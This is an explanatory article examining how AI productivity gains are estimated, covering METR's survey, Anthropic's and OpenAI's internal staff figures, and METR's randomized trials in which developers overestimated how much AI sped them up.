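Some respondents may have had good reasons for giving similar answers to both questions. People whose work consists of separate pieces should give about the same answer to each. The expected difference is also small for people with small gains. Someone who answered 1.4 months would be expected to answer 1.6 copies, and if they rounded to the nearest half, they would write 1.5 both times. METR also mentions that respondents might have guessed it would compare their answers and adjusted them.

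But if most people had used one number twice, their answers to the value questions would be almost perfectly correlated, and METR found only moderate correlations. Respondents gave different answers to different questions, but they did not clearly tend to give higher numbers for copies than for months. The differences look more like noise than a considered judgment about coordination.

The answers to the fraction question are harder to explain. METR meant the question to be roughly the inverse of the months question, so someone who would need two months without AI to match one month of AI-assisted work should produce about half as much value in one month without it. But METR found a "meaningful discrepancy" between the two. The conversion can't explain a difference between the medians, because taking the reciprocal of every answer reverses the order of the respondents but leaves the same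 person in the middle.

Diminishing returns could also explain the difference here. Suppose the value of someone's work grows with the square root of the time they spend, because they do the most important things first. If one month of work with AI is as valuable as two months without it, one month without AI would yield 1 ÷ √2 ≈ 71% of the value. This person should answer 2 months and 71%, which convert to 2x and 1.4x. Both answers are correct, yet the difference between them is as large as the whole range of METR's medians. Work with a deadline has the opposite effect. If a grant application takes one month with AI and two without, and is due in a month, the applicant may produce nothing of value without AI.

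The answer format may also affect the results. A respondent can freely write 10 months, but to report the same gain as a fraction, they would have to say that only 10% of their value would remain without AI. Someone reluctant to put that share below 30% won't report a gain above 3.3x.

Respondents differed in which value question they found most intuitive, and METR does not say any one wording is best. The results were broadly similar when METR used each person's preferred question. This gives some reassurance about the general size of the answers, but it doesn't show whether 1.4x or 2x is closer to the truth.

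### Consistent answers can share an error

METR asked about value in several ways, partly to check whether each respondent's answers were consistent. Its filter allowed for differences between the questions. Respondents got a point for inconsistency if their answers to the months and copies questions differed by a factor of three, or if their months answer and converted fraction differed by a factor of two. METR excluded few people for inconsistency.

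These checks can catch people who misread a question or typed at random, but not a mistaken belief about what work would be like without AI, because that belief underlies all the answers. Suppose a programmer's true value multiplier is 1.2x, but they have forgotten how quickly they used to write code by hand and think the multiplier is 2x. Their answers of 2 months, 2 copies and 50% would be consistent with each other but all wrong. METR calls the checks "not decisive" and says it has few ways to test whether perceptions match reality.

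A stricter check would use other data from the survey. METR asked respondents how they divided their working time and how much they used AI for each activity, and it notes that it could work out a plausible range of gains from this. For example, if someone uses AI for 30% of their working time and reports that their present tasks would take three times as long without it, then:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × g = 3

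so AI must make the assisted work g ≈ 7.7 times as fast. Whether that is believable depends on the work, but it is a claim about particular tasks, which is easier to examine than one about a whole job. It still relies on the respondent's own account of how they spend their time, and impossible divisions of time were the survey's most common fault.

### Why METR's own staff answered lower

People who used AI more, had used it longer, worked at startups, or used Claude Code or Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) tended to report larger gains in value. AI may help experienced users more, but the same pattern would appear if enthusiasts both use AI more and overrate it.

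METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group it studied. METR suggests that its staff may have lowered their answers because they know about its earlier findings that people overestimate their gains. This could have made their answers more accurate or too low. Alternatively, their gains may really be smaller, because they do different work or are less free to move towards tasks where AI helps most. METR weakly leans towards thinking its staff's answers are closer to the truth, but admits that it finds this hard to justify beyond the difference in the numbers.

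METR (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions from January 2026 to estimate that seven of its technical staff completed tasks with Claude Code about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. This limited evidence suggests that AI saves at least some of METR's staff a lot of time on certain tasks. But the researcher who made the estimate believed that the staff's overall productivity multipliers were substantially lower, so the large time savings and the staff's low answers about value may both be accurate.

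METR's list also leaves out the response rate. Its staff were far more likely to take part than the people it emailed. If people with large gains are more willing to answer a survey, a group with a high response rate will report lower numbers even if its members gain as much as everyone else. The staff's professional contacts also responded at a high rate, so if this explanation is right, their answers should be low too.

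METR could test whether knowing about earlier findings affects people's answers by telling a random half of its respondents about the overestimates in its 2025 trial before they answer. If that half gave lower answers, that would show the information has an effect. Finding out whether it makes people more accurate or just more cautious would require measuring their actual gains.

### Seven people at 10x or more

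METR examined in detail the seven respondents who gave answers of at least 10x to two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of two respondents' work, and was confident that both had overstated the change in value, at least as METR understood the term. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions did not match its impression of what agents can do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or output than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

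These cases are evidence that some very high answers are wrong, but they are weaker evidence about the typical answer. Seven people are 2% of the sample, so they have almost no effect on the median, though they would affect the mean more. If the other 342 respondents averaged 2x and these seven averaged 12x, the mean for all 349 would be 2.2x.

METR looked closely only at the highest answers. Someone who reports 2x when the truth is 1.3x would not stand out, nor would someone who reports 1.2x when the truth is 2x. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticized a similar imbalance in an Anthropic staff survey, where the company had followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk. METR did not ask its own respondents with high answers to reconsider, so its medians are unaffected, but its impression that people overstate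 their gains comes partly from checks that could find only overstatement.

METR concluded that averages as high as those it observed could be correct. It also saw a real possibility that people would have given lower numbers if they had thought for longer.

### What people would give up to keep AI

If AI tools double the value of people's work, people should be reluctant to lose them. METR therefore asked about willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. The median participant's answer implied they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month.

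If pay were proportional to output, a worker with a 2x multiplier who lost AI would lose half their pay, and a worker at 1.4x would lose 1 − 1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 29%. On this assumption, the median answer fits the bottom of METR's range for value and is well below the top.

But few employees' pay works like this. An engineer on a fixed salary would earn the same amount after a slow month, so they might refuse to give up even 5% of their pay for a tool that doubles their output. METR regards this as the main problem with the question, since most of the benefit goes to the employer. Other considerations raise the number. For example, people may dislike tedious work enough to pay to avoid it, even if AI saves them little time.

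The 29% is also a rough figure because Claude Opus 4.6 estimated respondents' base pay from their employer and location, and METR only partly checked the estimates. If someone would give up $3,000 and the model estimates their monthly pay at $10,000, the result is 30%, but if they actually earn $15,000, it should be 20%. The question was hypothetical, and answers varied widely, with some people valuing AI at more than their entire estimated pay. METR sees broad agreement between the average sacrifice and the average multiplier but considers the evidence weak.

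### Would METR's advice fix the problems?

METR mainly advises AI companies to define carefully what they want to measure and to ask about value rather than speed. This would keep one employee from reporting how fast AI does a task while another reports how much more useful their month was. But METR's own respondents had a definition of value, and their answers still varied with the question's wording. A better definition also wouldn't correct errors from respondents who misremember how long their work used to take.

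In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt would go further and focus on employees who know exactly what the different measures mean and care about forecasting AI, even if they are not a representative sample. They would probably be better at distinguishing the copies measure from the speed measure. But METR already worries that its respondents had thought more about AI than most people. Choosing such employees would reduce errors from misunderstanding the measures but could increase bias from an unrepresentative sample, unless the survey also compares their answers with those of ordinary employees.

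METR also recommends asking managers, or people whose job is to study productivity, about the employees at their company. It thinks their answers might be more grounded and less biased. The copies question suits managers because they decide how many people to hire and see what a team delivers rather than how quickly each step went. They can also compare employees with one another and with earlier years. Still, a manager whose whole team uses AI has no unaided team for comparison, and one who approved a large AI budget has a reason to think it was worth the money. The survey included 48 founders and managers, but they mostly seem to have answered about themselves.

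A larger sample, which METR also advises, reduces the effect of chance but not the bias from a 2% response rate. If the survey in the earlier example had been emailed to 100,000 people instead of 1,000, it would have drawn 600 respondents at 1.2x and 1,400 at 2x, and the median would have been just as wrong. A company surveying its own staff could reduce this bias by getting nearly everyone to answer.

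METR would also shorten the survey, since many participants complained of fatigue. A shorter survey leaves less room for asking about value several times. A company could instead ask each respondent one randomly chosen value question. This would let it compare the wordings without respondents trying to make their answers match, though it could no longer compare one person's answers with each other.

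The most ambitious suggestion is to repeat the questions about giving up AI and, with some probability, actually take away respondents' access for a month. Economists often do this by asking each person for the lowest payment they would accept, then drawing an offer at random. If the offer is at least that high, the person receives it and gives up the tool. Otherwise, they keep the tool and receive no payment. The best strategy is to answer honestly, because someone who would accept $3,000 would miss out on a $4,000 offer if they had demanded $6,000, and might have to give up AI for $1,500 if they had named $1,000.

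This would give respondents a reason to think carefully, but it would measure what AI is worth to the worker, which may differ greatly from what it adds to the work. Asking employers the same question, as METR proposes, would address this. An employer who believes AI doubles an engineer's output should want compensation for half a month of the engineer's current output. In hindsight, METR also suggests asking workers about other useful tools, such as the internet and calendar systems. If people demanded almost as much to give up their calendar, 29% of salary would be weaker evidence of doubled output.

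A month without AI might also show how much people get done without it, if the people who lost access were chosen at random. If they were chosen by the price they asked to give up AI, those who gained most from it would ask for the most and usually keep their tools, so the people working without AI would be those who needed it least.

METR's newer trial (METR, 2026) shows how hard it is to get developers to cooperate. It paid them $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Some developers stayed out altogether, and 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

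Taking AI away for a whole month would make it harder for participants to hold back individual tasks, because the ban would cover all their work. But METR expects that assigning each person to work either with or without AI would make refusals worse and effects harder to detect. Participants could also put off work that suits AI until their access returned, which would understate how much losing it slowed them down. Others would be slow at first because they were out of practice at working without it. METR's November pilot avoided refusals by giving everyone AI, so it could measure only the gain from a newer model.

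METR wants to survey the same participants again over time, to compare their prediction of 2.5x for March 2027 with what they report then. This would expose careless forecasts but not a constant error, since a person who always reports twice their true multiplier could predict their future answer perfectly.

METR also hoped to repeat the survey inside major AI companies, asking each the same questions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team later spent 11 weeks studying one of them, Anthropic, between August and October 2026. The team reviewed the company's employee surveys and interviewed roughly 15 of its staff.

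## Staff polls inside AI companies

Anthropic has published results from at least five polls of its own staff since August 2025. Three of them produced these estimates of productivity:

| Poll | Staff | What they estimated | Answers as multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 | How much more they get done with Claude | Average 1.5x |
| February 2026 | 16 | Gain from Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2x, mean 2.52x, range 1.3x to 8x |
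| March 2026 | 130 | Output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI | Median and geometric mean both about 4x |

The other two polls were small. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 included a survey of model use that had fewer than 20 participants, according to METR (2026). Anthropic later asked 18 staff whether Mythos Preview could replace a junior colleague.

The multipliers in the table rise from 1.5x to 4x over seven months. Better models probably explain part of the rise, but the participants, the questions and the type of average changed too.

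### August 2025: slightly less time, much more output

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. Anthropic recruited 68 of them through posts on Slack, a workplace messaging app, and the other 64 by writing directly to 207 people in 20 teams. Staff were assessing their employer's main product, and Anthropic warns that their answers could be inflated because they were not anonymous. Comparing the 68 volunteers with the 64 people approached directly would give some idea of how much enthusiasm affected the average.

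On average, staff used Claude in 59% of their work and reported a productivity gain of 50%. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a gain of 20%. If unassisted work went at its old pace, Claude must have made the assisted work about 1.85 times as fast in 2025, because 0.41 + 0.59 × 1.85 ≈ 1.5. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 1.7 times. Most of the increase in the reported gain therefore came from using Claude for more of the work, rather than from a larger gain each time. The 2024 figures depend on memory, which Anthropic considers unreliable.

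The average of 50% also depends on how Anthropic scored its top answer, "more than 100%", which 14% of respondents chose. If Anthropic counted these people as gaining 100% but they had actually gained 300%, the average should have been 78%.

Staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without it. They mentioned interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests and small repairs that nobody had found time for. Since Claude assisted with 59% of all work, about 16% of the total was new. If these percentages are shares of working time and the 50% gain applies equally to old and new work, the multiplier ranges from 0.84 × 1.5 ≈ 1.26x, if the new work is worth nothing, to 1.5x, if it is worth as much per hour as everything else. So even if everyone judged their own speed correctly, a 50% gain could mean as little as 26% more value.

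Anthropic also asked about time and output separately for each kind of task, such as debugging. People typically spent slightly less time on each kind of task and produced considerably more output. But some spent much more time because they were cleaning up Claude's code, trying to understand code they had not written, or persisting with problems they would once have abandoned. Asking these people how many hours they had saved would miss most of what had changed.

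In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated their gains from AI. Anthropic replied that the tasks that slowed those developers down were the kinds its own staff said they kept for themselves, such as work that needs a lot of unwritten knowledge about the code. This may be right, as more than half the staff said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, so they were at least selective about what they delegated. But the evidence that they chose the right tasks comes from the same people who estimated the gain.

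### Sixteen answers about Opus 4.6

With 16 participants, one person's answer can change the mean substantially. If one answer of 700% were excluded, the mean uplift from Opus 4.6 would fall from 152% to about 115%, close to the median of 100%.

Anthropic ran the survey mainly to learn whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, and productivity was a secondary subject. It asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic) within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR examined this part of the survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

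The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who considered it almost impossible and someone who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same option. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

METR also thought the survey's wording might encourage staff to understate what the model could do. Anthropic had introduced the survey as a main input for deciding whether Opus 4.6 had reached a higher risk level in its safety policy, and the table containing the main question asked for abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems minor. It had stronger doubts about whether people can judge AI's effect on their work at all, especially what a model they have only used briefly might do with better tools.

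Five of the 16 participants at first chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But it told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one had not directly answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

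METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this judgment on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR reports that Anthropic removed nothing.

The missing response concerned replacing a junior researcher, so it doesn't affect the productivity figures, but the follow-up is still relevant to them. According to Anthropic, the people it contacted had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic when they reconsidered. If almost a third of a small group can misread a question or change their minds, a quick poll of 130 colleagues probably contains similar mistakes.

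### What Anthropic has said about 4x

Anthropic first published the 4x figure in April 2026, in the system card for Mythos Preview. Scores for Anthropic's models had begun to rise faster, and the company wanted to show that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. It argued, among other things, that even a gain of about 4x for individuals would speed up overall progress by less than 2x.

The company said the answers varied widely. It took the result seriously and called it "consistent with our own internal experience of the model". It did not report the question or the number of respondents.

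In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt complained that the survey was almost the only direct public evidence of how much Mythos Preview sped up work at Anthropic. Outsiders could not try the model because Anthropic had decided against a general release. Greenblatt wanted the company to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it, and to admit it if the survey had been low-effort. He also wanted precise estimates from senior people such as Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

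Anthropic described the poll's method in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, and Greenblatt thanked it for doing so. The same card had further results on whether Mythos Preview could replace junior staff. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, says they show a very large gap between what staff thought the model could already do and what they thought likely within three months. Staff gave it nearly even odds of handling ambiguous week-long tasks by then, though most did not expect it to fully replace an L4.

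Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, briefly describes the 4x poll and refers readers to the Opus 4.7 card for more on the method. In March, the company polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Anthropic expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower" but found the overall claim plausible.

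The median and geometric mean are about the same, which indicates that the 4x figure did not come from a few extreme answers. About half the respondents must have answered 4x or more, so if the figure is too high, a large part of the group overestimated.

Anthropic also gave staff an early version of the model only on February 24, so anyone who answered in March had used it for five weeks at most. That is long enough to notice how quickly it writes code, but perhaps not to discover how much of the code needs repair. Anthropic described a similar problem in the April card. During the first weeks, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. When the company investigated, each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had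 specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had investigated only positive claims, so it would not have found any contributions that people had underrated.

The card also gives examples of work that took longer than it first appeared to. A user asked Mythos Preview for a tutorial on adapting code to a different type of chip, and it produced a long document with interactive figures. Over the next 38 turns, the user found four factual errors, including one in the tutorial's central argument, and still found errors after twice asking the model to check its facts. Someone estimating the productivity gain on the day the document appeared would have given a much higher number than someone who had finished correcting it.

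### Old projects and new tasks

In May, before the June account, METR guessed that people answering Anthropic's surveys were thinking of the tasks they do now that they have AI. If so, they were reporting a new-task multiplier, which tends to be higher than the gain in value. But the phrase about projects staff would have worked on "regardless" seems to rule this out.

If respondents followed that wording, however, their claim is stronger. The old-task multiplier is normally the lowest of the three measures, so a true 4x on old tasks would mean the value of people's work had risen at least fourfold.

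An old-task multiplier of 4x is hard to achieve across a whole job. It means doing everything from a former 40-hour week in ten hours. If eight of the 40 hours were meetings that AI cannot shorten, the other 32 hours of work would have to fit into two, which requires a 16x speed-up.

The 4x figure is easier to believe if respondents left out meetings and similar duties, as they may have done because Anthropic asked about output on projects. But then it describes only part of the job. Projects are also broader than tasks, so the answers could still include the extra tasks METR was worried about. For example, a researcher might study the same question as they would have without AI, but run six additional analyses and build a dashboard to display them. All of this would count as output on a project they would have worked on anyway.

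Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower than respondents reported, but it doesn't say how much lower. It explains in a footnote that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about "subtleties in the question definition", and it also cites METR's evidence that developers overestimate their gains.

METR's own survey covered the same months, and its median answers were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. Most of its respondents would not have had access to Mythos Preview. For people with a stronger model, 4x looks ordinary as an estimate of speed but would be very high as an estimate of value.

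### Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55x

Greenblatt's own best guess for Mythos Preview was a serial multiplier of about 1.55x, or about 1.75x for research engineering alone. Redwood Research, which published the figure, warned that it was "low confidence, low precision". Greenblatt did not derive it from data, and when a reader challenged him, he mentioned conversations with Anthropic employees and his own use of the model. He gave two decimal places only because rounding would have hidden the difference from his guess of 1.3x for Opus 4.5.

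He also believed that reasonably informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would put the serial multiplier closer to 1.5x than to 4x. This is second-hand, and employees who discuss such things with a forecaster are not typical. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also given low figures. In a podcast interview released in February 2026, he put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from maybe 5% six months earlier. Anthropic's staff reported gains in their own productivity of 50% around the earlier date and 100% around the later one. Amodei was probably describing the effect on the company's work as a whole, which could be much smaller than the effect on each person.

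Greenblatt and the staff could both be right, because a serial multiplier and a gain in output are different quantities. But the difference between copies and speed isn't enough to reconcile their estimates. If respondents were imagining four copies of themselves, the serial multiplier would be about 2.6x at λ = 0.7, and λ would have to be about 0.3 for it to be 1.55x.

Task substitution can close the gap more easily. If people divide their time as before and AI makes 14% of the week's work 22 times as fast, the new-task multiplier is 0.86 + 0.14 × 22 ≈ 4x, while the value multiplier is 22^0.14 ≈ 1.54x. An employee who produced many quick scripts and charts that week could report 4x in good faith.

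They could also both be right if staff answered only for their hands-on project work. A 4x speed-up on that work gives a 1.55x multiplier for the whole job if project work took up between about a third and a half of the working week before AI. The exact share depends on how well extra project work can substitute for the rest of the job.

The polls and Greenblatt's guesses differ more clearly on the latest models. The median answer doubled between the February poll about Opus 4.6 and the March poll about Mythos Preview. Greenblatt's guess rose by only about a fifth from the older Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. METR's November pilot shows that a newer model can nearly double people's speed, since participants worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. But they were making one script run faster, a task with an unusually clear measure of success.

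### Why Anthropic finds large gains plausible

Anthropic says its other observations are consistent with the poll, and that a significant fraction of its technical staff now do their core work several times faster than they could without AI. Its engineers also merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

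Some of its examples involve very large time savings. In one, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days. Engineers would have had to diagnose the failure anyway, so the case fits the wording of the March poll.

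In April 2026, Claude delivered over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. If the engineer spent two weeks on it, the new-task multiplier would be about 100x. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not have happened without Claude. They were useful, but the company had evidently not considered them worth four years of an engineer's time, so the gain in value must be smaller than the time saved suggests.

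Anthropic also reports a test in which Claude must make the code for training a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. These results are some evidence that certain research tasks now take a fraction of the time. They are weaker evidence about a whole job, because someone had already chosen the goal and the measure of success.

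Choosing what to do next seems harder to speed up. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would have done. A Claude judge that knew how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who still has to make most of these decisions cannot become four times as productive just because experiments run faster.

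An employee's answer may also leave out work that falls on colleagues. As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review of it became a bottleneck. Suppose each change takes one engineer an hour to write and another an hour to review, and AI cuts the writing to 15 minutes. Each engineer can truthfully say that they write code four times as fast, but the team now spends 1.25 hours per change instead of two, so its multiplier is only 1.6x. Claude now also reviews code at Anthropic, which should raise the team's multiplier, but only if people are willing to do less checking themselves.

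### Later evidence from Anthropic

METR commented on the March poll in September 2026, in an assessment that Anthropic printed in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. METR suspected that the self-reports behind the 4x figure for Mythos Preview "may have been overestimated". It added that it had not set out to judge Anthropic's method and had no estimate of its own. It was assessing a different model, using information from Anthropic, an interview with one employee and a few of its own tests.

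In the same assessment, METR expected Mythos 5.1 to raise productivity more than Mythos Preview had. So even if 4x was too high in March, the gain from later models could be closer to 4x. Anthropic did not report a new staff poll in the September card, relying instead on capability scores and on internal measures of research speed that it mostly keeps secret. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's position in August was that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

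### OpenAI's agent-workdays

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures about its own researchers in *Research acceleration*, but they did not come from a poll. According to the investor Tunguz, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human workday in mid-August, and the typical researcher had four agents working in parallel. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human help. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these numbers.

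The 3.1 figure measures how much the agents work, not what they achieve. Tunguz uses it to claim that AI makes people three times as productive, but an agent that spends all day on a problem a researcher could solve in an hour adds a full workday to the count.

Tunguz estimates that researchers get about twice as much done. He assumes that agents run through the night and that half of what they produce is wasted, because half the tasks needed human help. Neither assumption follows from the figures. Four agents could complete 3.1 workdays by each running for a little over six hours during the day. The tasks that needed help still succeeded, so they took some of a researcher's time, but their output wasn't wasted.

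OpenAI's spending is more informative than the answers to METR's hypothetical question about giving up AI, because OpenAI is paying real money. Tunguz reports that the median researcher's daily bill for running models rose from $14 in late March to over $600 in mid-August. At $600 a day, the bill for 250 working days is $150,000. If a researcher costs OpenAI $1 million a year and produces work worth that much, a 15% productivity gain covers that bill. The top tenth of researchers spend more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year, and would need a multiplier of at least 2.75x on the same assumptions. But OpenAI may not require every researcher's spending to pay off, and running its own models probably costs it less than these amounts.

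## Experiments that compare belief with measured time

A randomized trial includes people working without AI, which a staff poll or a bill for running models does not. If the participants also estimate how much AI helped them, researchers can compare those estimates with the measured effect. METR did this with 16 software developers in early 2025. The developers believed AI had made them faster, but their tasks took longer when they could use it.

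### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker and colleagues, who ran the trial for METR, recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, participants had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid participants $150 an hour.

Each developer first listed real work they wanted to do on the project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split bigger jobs into tasks of two hours or less where possible. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, METR randomly decided, usually by a simulated coin toss, whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but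 not generative AI.

Because developers listed their tasks before the coin toss, AI could not change which tasks METR compared. A trial that counts lines of code or pull requests lacks this protection, since people using AI may write longer code or split the same work into more pieces.

Developers usually recorded their screens as they worked. They also reported how long they worked on each task, including changes a reviewer asked for but not the days spent waiting for review. One task was to fix a function that treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned to the group without AI and took 24 minutes.

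At the end of the study, METR asked the developers how much AI had changed the time they needed. An answer of 2 meant that AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 that it had made them half as fast, and 1 that it had made no difference. METR held the exit interviews between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, so some developers had to recall work from weeks earlier.

### A gap of about 40 points

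Developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but this overstates the effect, because chance had made them slightly harder. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

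The variable AI equals 1 for tasks where the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 for the rest. The coefficient β therefore compares tasks that developers had expected to take equally long, and e^β − 1 is the percentage change in time. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39%, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. Both groups' predictions were further from the result than the developers' were.

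| | Change in time with AI | As a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 1.64x |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured effect | +19% | 0.84x |

The perception gap is the difference between the last two rows, 19 − (−20) = 39 percentage points. Measured from the forecast, it is 43 points. Work that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80. They therefore overestimated their multiplier by about half (119 ÷ 80 ≈ 1.5).

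The overestimate is better established than the slowdown. If the true effect were 2% more time, the bottom of the interval, AI would have made almost no difference, but the developers' belief would still be 22 points too favorable. This comparison ignores the sampling error in the average belief, which also came from only 16 people.

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the time tasks actually took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. The developers also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected to save a third of the time or more, and it slowed them down most where they expected to save the least. So a developer's answers may be a reasonable guide to which tasks suit AI, even if the average gain they report is far too high.

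### Objections to the result

Sixteen developers are a small sample, and the interval barely excludes zero. Tasks by the same person tend to resemble one another, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Becker and colleagues tried two standard corrections and got similar intervals. A third method, which repeatedly resamples developers and then their tasks, gave a somewhat wider interval, and a slightly wider one would include zero. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so the average does not depend on one or two extreme cases. But 16 people with long experience of mature projects can't represent developers in general, and Becker and colleagues don't claim they do.

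Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Almost all the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. If they were still learning, those who already knew Cursor should have done better, and the others should have improved with practice. But Becker and colleagues found that developers who knew Cursor were slowed down about as much as the rest, and that leaving out up to the first eight AI tasks from each person made little difference to the result.

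One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that long practice might help. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. This developer had been slower with AI, and with both developers included, the estimated gain fell to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether long practice helps.

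Becker and colleagues largely accept the objection that the developers were unusually expert. They say the likely causes of the slowdown include the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. It could be a real help on unfamiliar tasks. One developer, who was using a feature of the version-control program Git for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

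Another problem is that the developers reported their own times. Those who believed in AI might have reported tasks done with it as shorter than they were, which would hide part of a slowdown. Becker and colleagues compared the reported times with the lengths of the screen recordings. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% according to the recordings and 24% according to the reports.

The possibility that developers did more work on the tasks with AI is harder to dismiss. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the task, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code isn't necessarily better. If the extra code was useful, comparing times would leave out its value. But developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than those who said it had not, which is evidence against this explanation.

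The slowdown is surprising because developers were free to ignore AI whenever it didn't help, so those who judged it correctly should have been no slower than without it. Becker and colleagues think that over-optimism led developers to use AI when they would have been better off without it. Some developers also said they overused AI because they were in an experiment, but those who reported normal use were slowed down too.

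Developers did most of the tasks with the AI tools of February and March 2025, and the agents they use now can complete much longer pieces of work unaided. The gap is also unsuitable as a standard correction for survey answers. Dividing a 2026 answer of 2x by 1.5 gives 1.3x, but the 1.5 comes from different tools and a narrow group of people. It also concerns the time taken by a fixed list of tasks, whereas the survey answer may be about the value of a month's work.

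### The trial that people would not join

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to find out how the effect had changed. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part, and the trial covered more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and less mature. METR kept the main design but paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | As a multiplier |
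|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

The estimate for the returning developers went from a loss to a gain, but the interval for each group in the newer trial includes zero effect, and six of the original 16 developers did not return. The new developers' smaller gain is also a little surprising. If large, familiar projects were the main reason for the earlier slowdown, people with smaller and newer projects should have gained more. The intervals overlap so much that the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

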